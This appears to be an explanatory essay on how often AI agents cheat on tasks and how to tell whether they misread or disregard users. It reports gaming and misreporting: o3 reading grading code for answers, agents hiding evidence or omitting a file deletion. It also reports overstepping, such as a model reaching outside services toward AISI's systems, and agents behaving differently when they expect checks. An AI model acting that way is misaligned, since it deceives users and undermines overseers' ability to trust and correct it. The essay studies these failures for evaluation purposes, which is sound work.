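In METR's 2025 study of frontier models, o3 was asked to make a program run faster, but it searched the grading software for the correct answer the software had already calculated and returned that. It cheated in about 30% of runs on one set of research tasks but only 0.7% on a larger set of software tasks. One likely reason is that the model could read the scoring code in the research tasks. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* separately compared five models, and o3 cheated by far the most, often after being told not to.

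Newer models differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for its Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at the other extreme, cheated in 62.8% of runs. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them.

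This wide range suggests that making models more capable doesn't have to make them cheat often. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar view after testing models' hacking skills with tasks that require finding a hidden string of characters without breaking the rules. Every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat, with GPT-5.4 doing so at a rate of 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. But cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability, and AISI concluded that the details of training matter a great deal.

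A low rate on one set of tasks may not carry over to another. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that an earlier model in the same series as GPT-6.2 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment more often than two of its predecessors did in simulated hacking tests. The testers had turned off the filters meant to block such attacks, and they tested a different version from the one in Gray Swan's ranking, so the results don't conflict. But they show why an average over 25 scenarios can't represent everything an agent might do.

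There is plenty of evidence from outside the laboratory, but it is weak. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts, which a language model sorted into categories. Only 6.0% concern reward hacking and 9.1% sycophancy, while 43.4% concern agents that were too eager, a category that could include many misunderstandings. Nobody has verified these reports, and people are more likely to post about a deleted database than about a session in which nothing went wrong. The collection gives some idea of the variety of failures but not of how common they are.

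### Misreading the user or disregarding the user

An agent that cheats may have misunderstood what the user wanted, or it may have understood and done something else. These two explanations lead to different predictions, so evidence can help distinguish them, even though philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what it takes for a machine to pursue a goal.

One of Gray Swan's scenarios shows why watching an agent is seldom enough to tell why it acted. As Faisal describes it, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. It may have taken "free up space" to cover any large file, or it may have recognised that the other team would object and deleted the file because that completed the task. The deletion fits both explanations, and the missing report doesn't help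 much to distinguish them, since an agent might omit the deletion either because it saw nothing wrong or because it preferred not to mention it.

Some behaviour is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. When METR asked o3 whether its plan to cheat fitted the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. AISI found cases in which a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then took the action. An agent described in Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* ignored an instruction to use particular software and inserted code to erase evidence of what it had done instead. An agent that thought its method was acceptable would have had little reason to hide it. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against a user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its task and engaged in some deception. METR selected these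 cases because the conflict with the user was clear, so they show that such behaviour happens but not how often.

Some cheating looks more like a misreading of the instructions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on teams of agents, using six frontier models and 20,111 agents in all. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of the agents cheated in the first round, before seeing other agents' work. An agent could reasonably take that instruction to mean that only the tests mattered.

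A system can also have the relevant knowledge without using it. A model that says "no" when asked whether its actions matched the user's wishes may never have considered this while it was working, just as a person driving home on a familiar route can forget the shopping but know, when asked, that they had meant to stop. This is a third possibility, besides misreading the user's intention and disregarding it, and a reminder to consult that intention might be enough to correct it. This explanation fits o3 poorly, because telling o3 not to cheat often failed to stop it.

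### Tests that help to tell them apart

Researchers can change what the agent knows about the user's wishes and see whether its behaviour changes. Suppose they add an instruction to the storage task not to delete files another team is using. An agent that had misread the task might still delete the file by mistake 5% of the time, while one that disregards the user might delete it 60% of the time. Each deletion after the added instruction would then make the odds that the agent disregards the user 12 times higher.

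If the agent stops deleting the file, the result is harder to interpret. It may have misread the original request, or it may follow only explicit rules, even though it knew what the user wanted all along. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) offers a way to separate these explanations. The benchmark plants shortcuts in coding tasks so that software can reliably detect when an agent takes one, and it varies how much the prompt reveals about them. An agent that avoids the shortcuts named in the prompt has followed a rule, but one that also avoids shortcuts the prompt doesn't cover is more likely to be following the purpose behind the rule.

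Vaid showed some agents a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted and showed others the same cheat labelled as rejected. Nearly all the agents copied the accepted cheat, perhaps because they took the label as permission. Most also copied the rejected cheat, which permission can't explain. They may have treated the teammate's work as an example of how to do the task and given the label too little weight, much as children copy useless steps from a demonstration. On new problems, with no teammates' work to look at, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

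Asking the agent directly takes little effort, but the timing and wording matter. An agent questioned about its own cheating may defend it, and AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating. Researchers could instead start a new conversation with no task to complete, describe the plan as another agent's work, and ask what the user would think of it. If the agent correctly predicted the user's objection but carried out the plan anyway, that would suggest disregard for the user's wishes, as with the robot that stacks papers. But an evaluation simulator would give whatever answer it expected its questioner to approve, so the agent's answer is more trustworthy when it agrees with other evidence.

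Written reasoning is one such source. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) summarises experiments in which models received clues to the answers of difficult questions. When a model needed to reason in writing to use a clue, its reasoning almost always showed that it was using one. AISI found that models often cheated without any written reasoning about it. These findings are compatible because many cheats are simple enough to need no written planning. If a model mentions the user's wishes in its reasoning and then sets them aside, this is therefore strong evidence that it disregarded them, but failing to mention them is only weak evidence that it didn't.

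Tasks with no honest solution are also informative, since the agent has to either admit failure or break the rules. AISI once set such a task by accident when it misconfigured a hacking test. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. That suggests it wasn't just confused about one step, although it may still have believed that any way of getting the test's hidden string was fair.

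Finally, researchers can vary whether the agent expects anyone to check its work. An agent that knows it is cheating may be more careful when it expects a check, while one that has misread the task has no reason to change its behaviour. This comparison works only if the agent believes what the researchers tell it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and an agent that recognises both conditions as tests may behave equally well in each.
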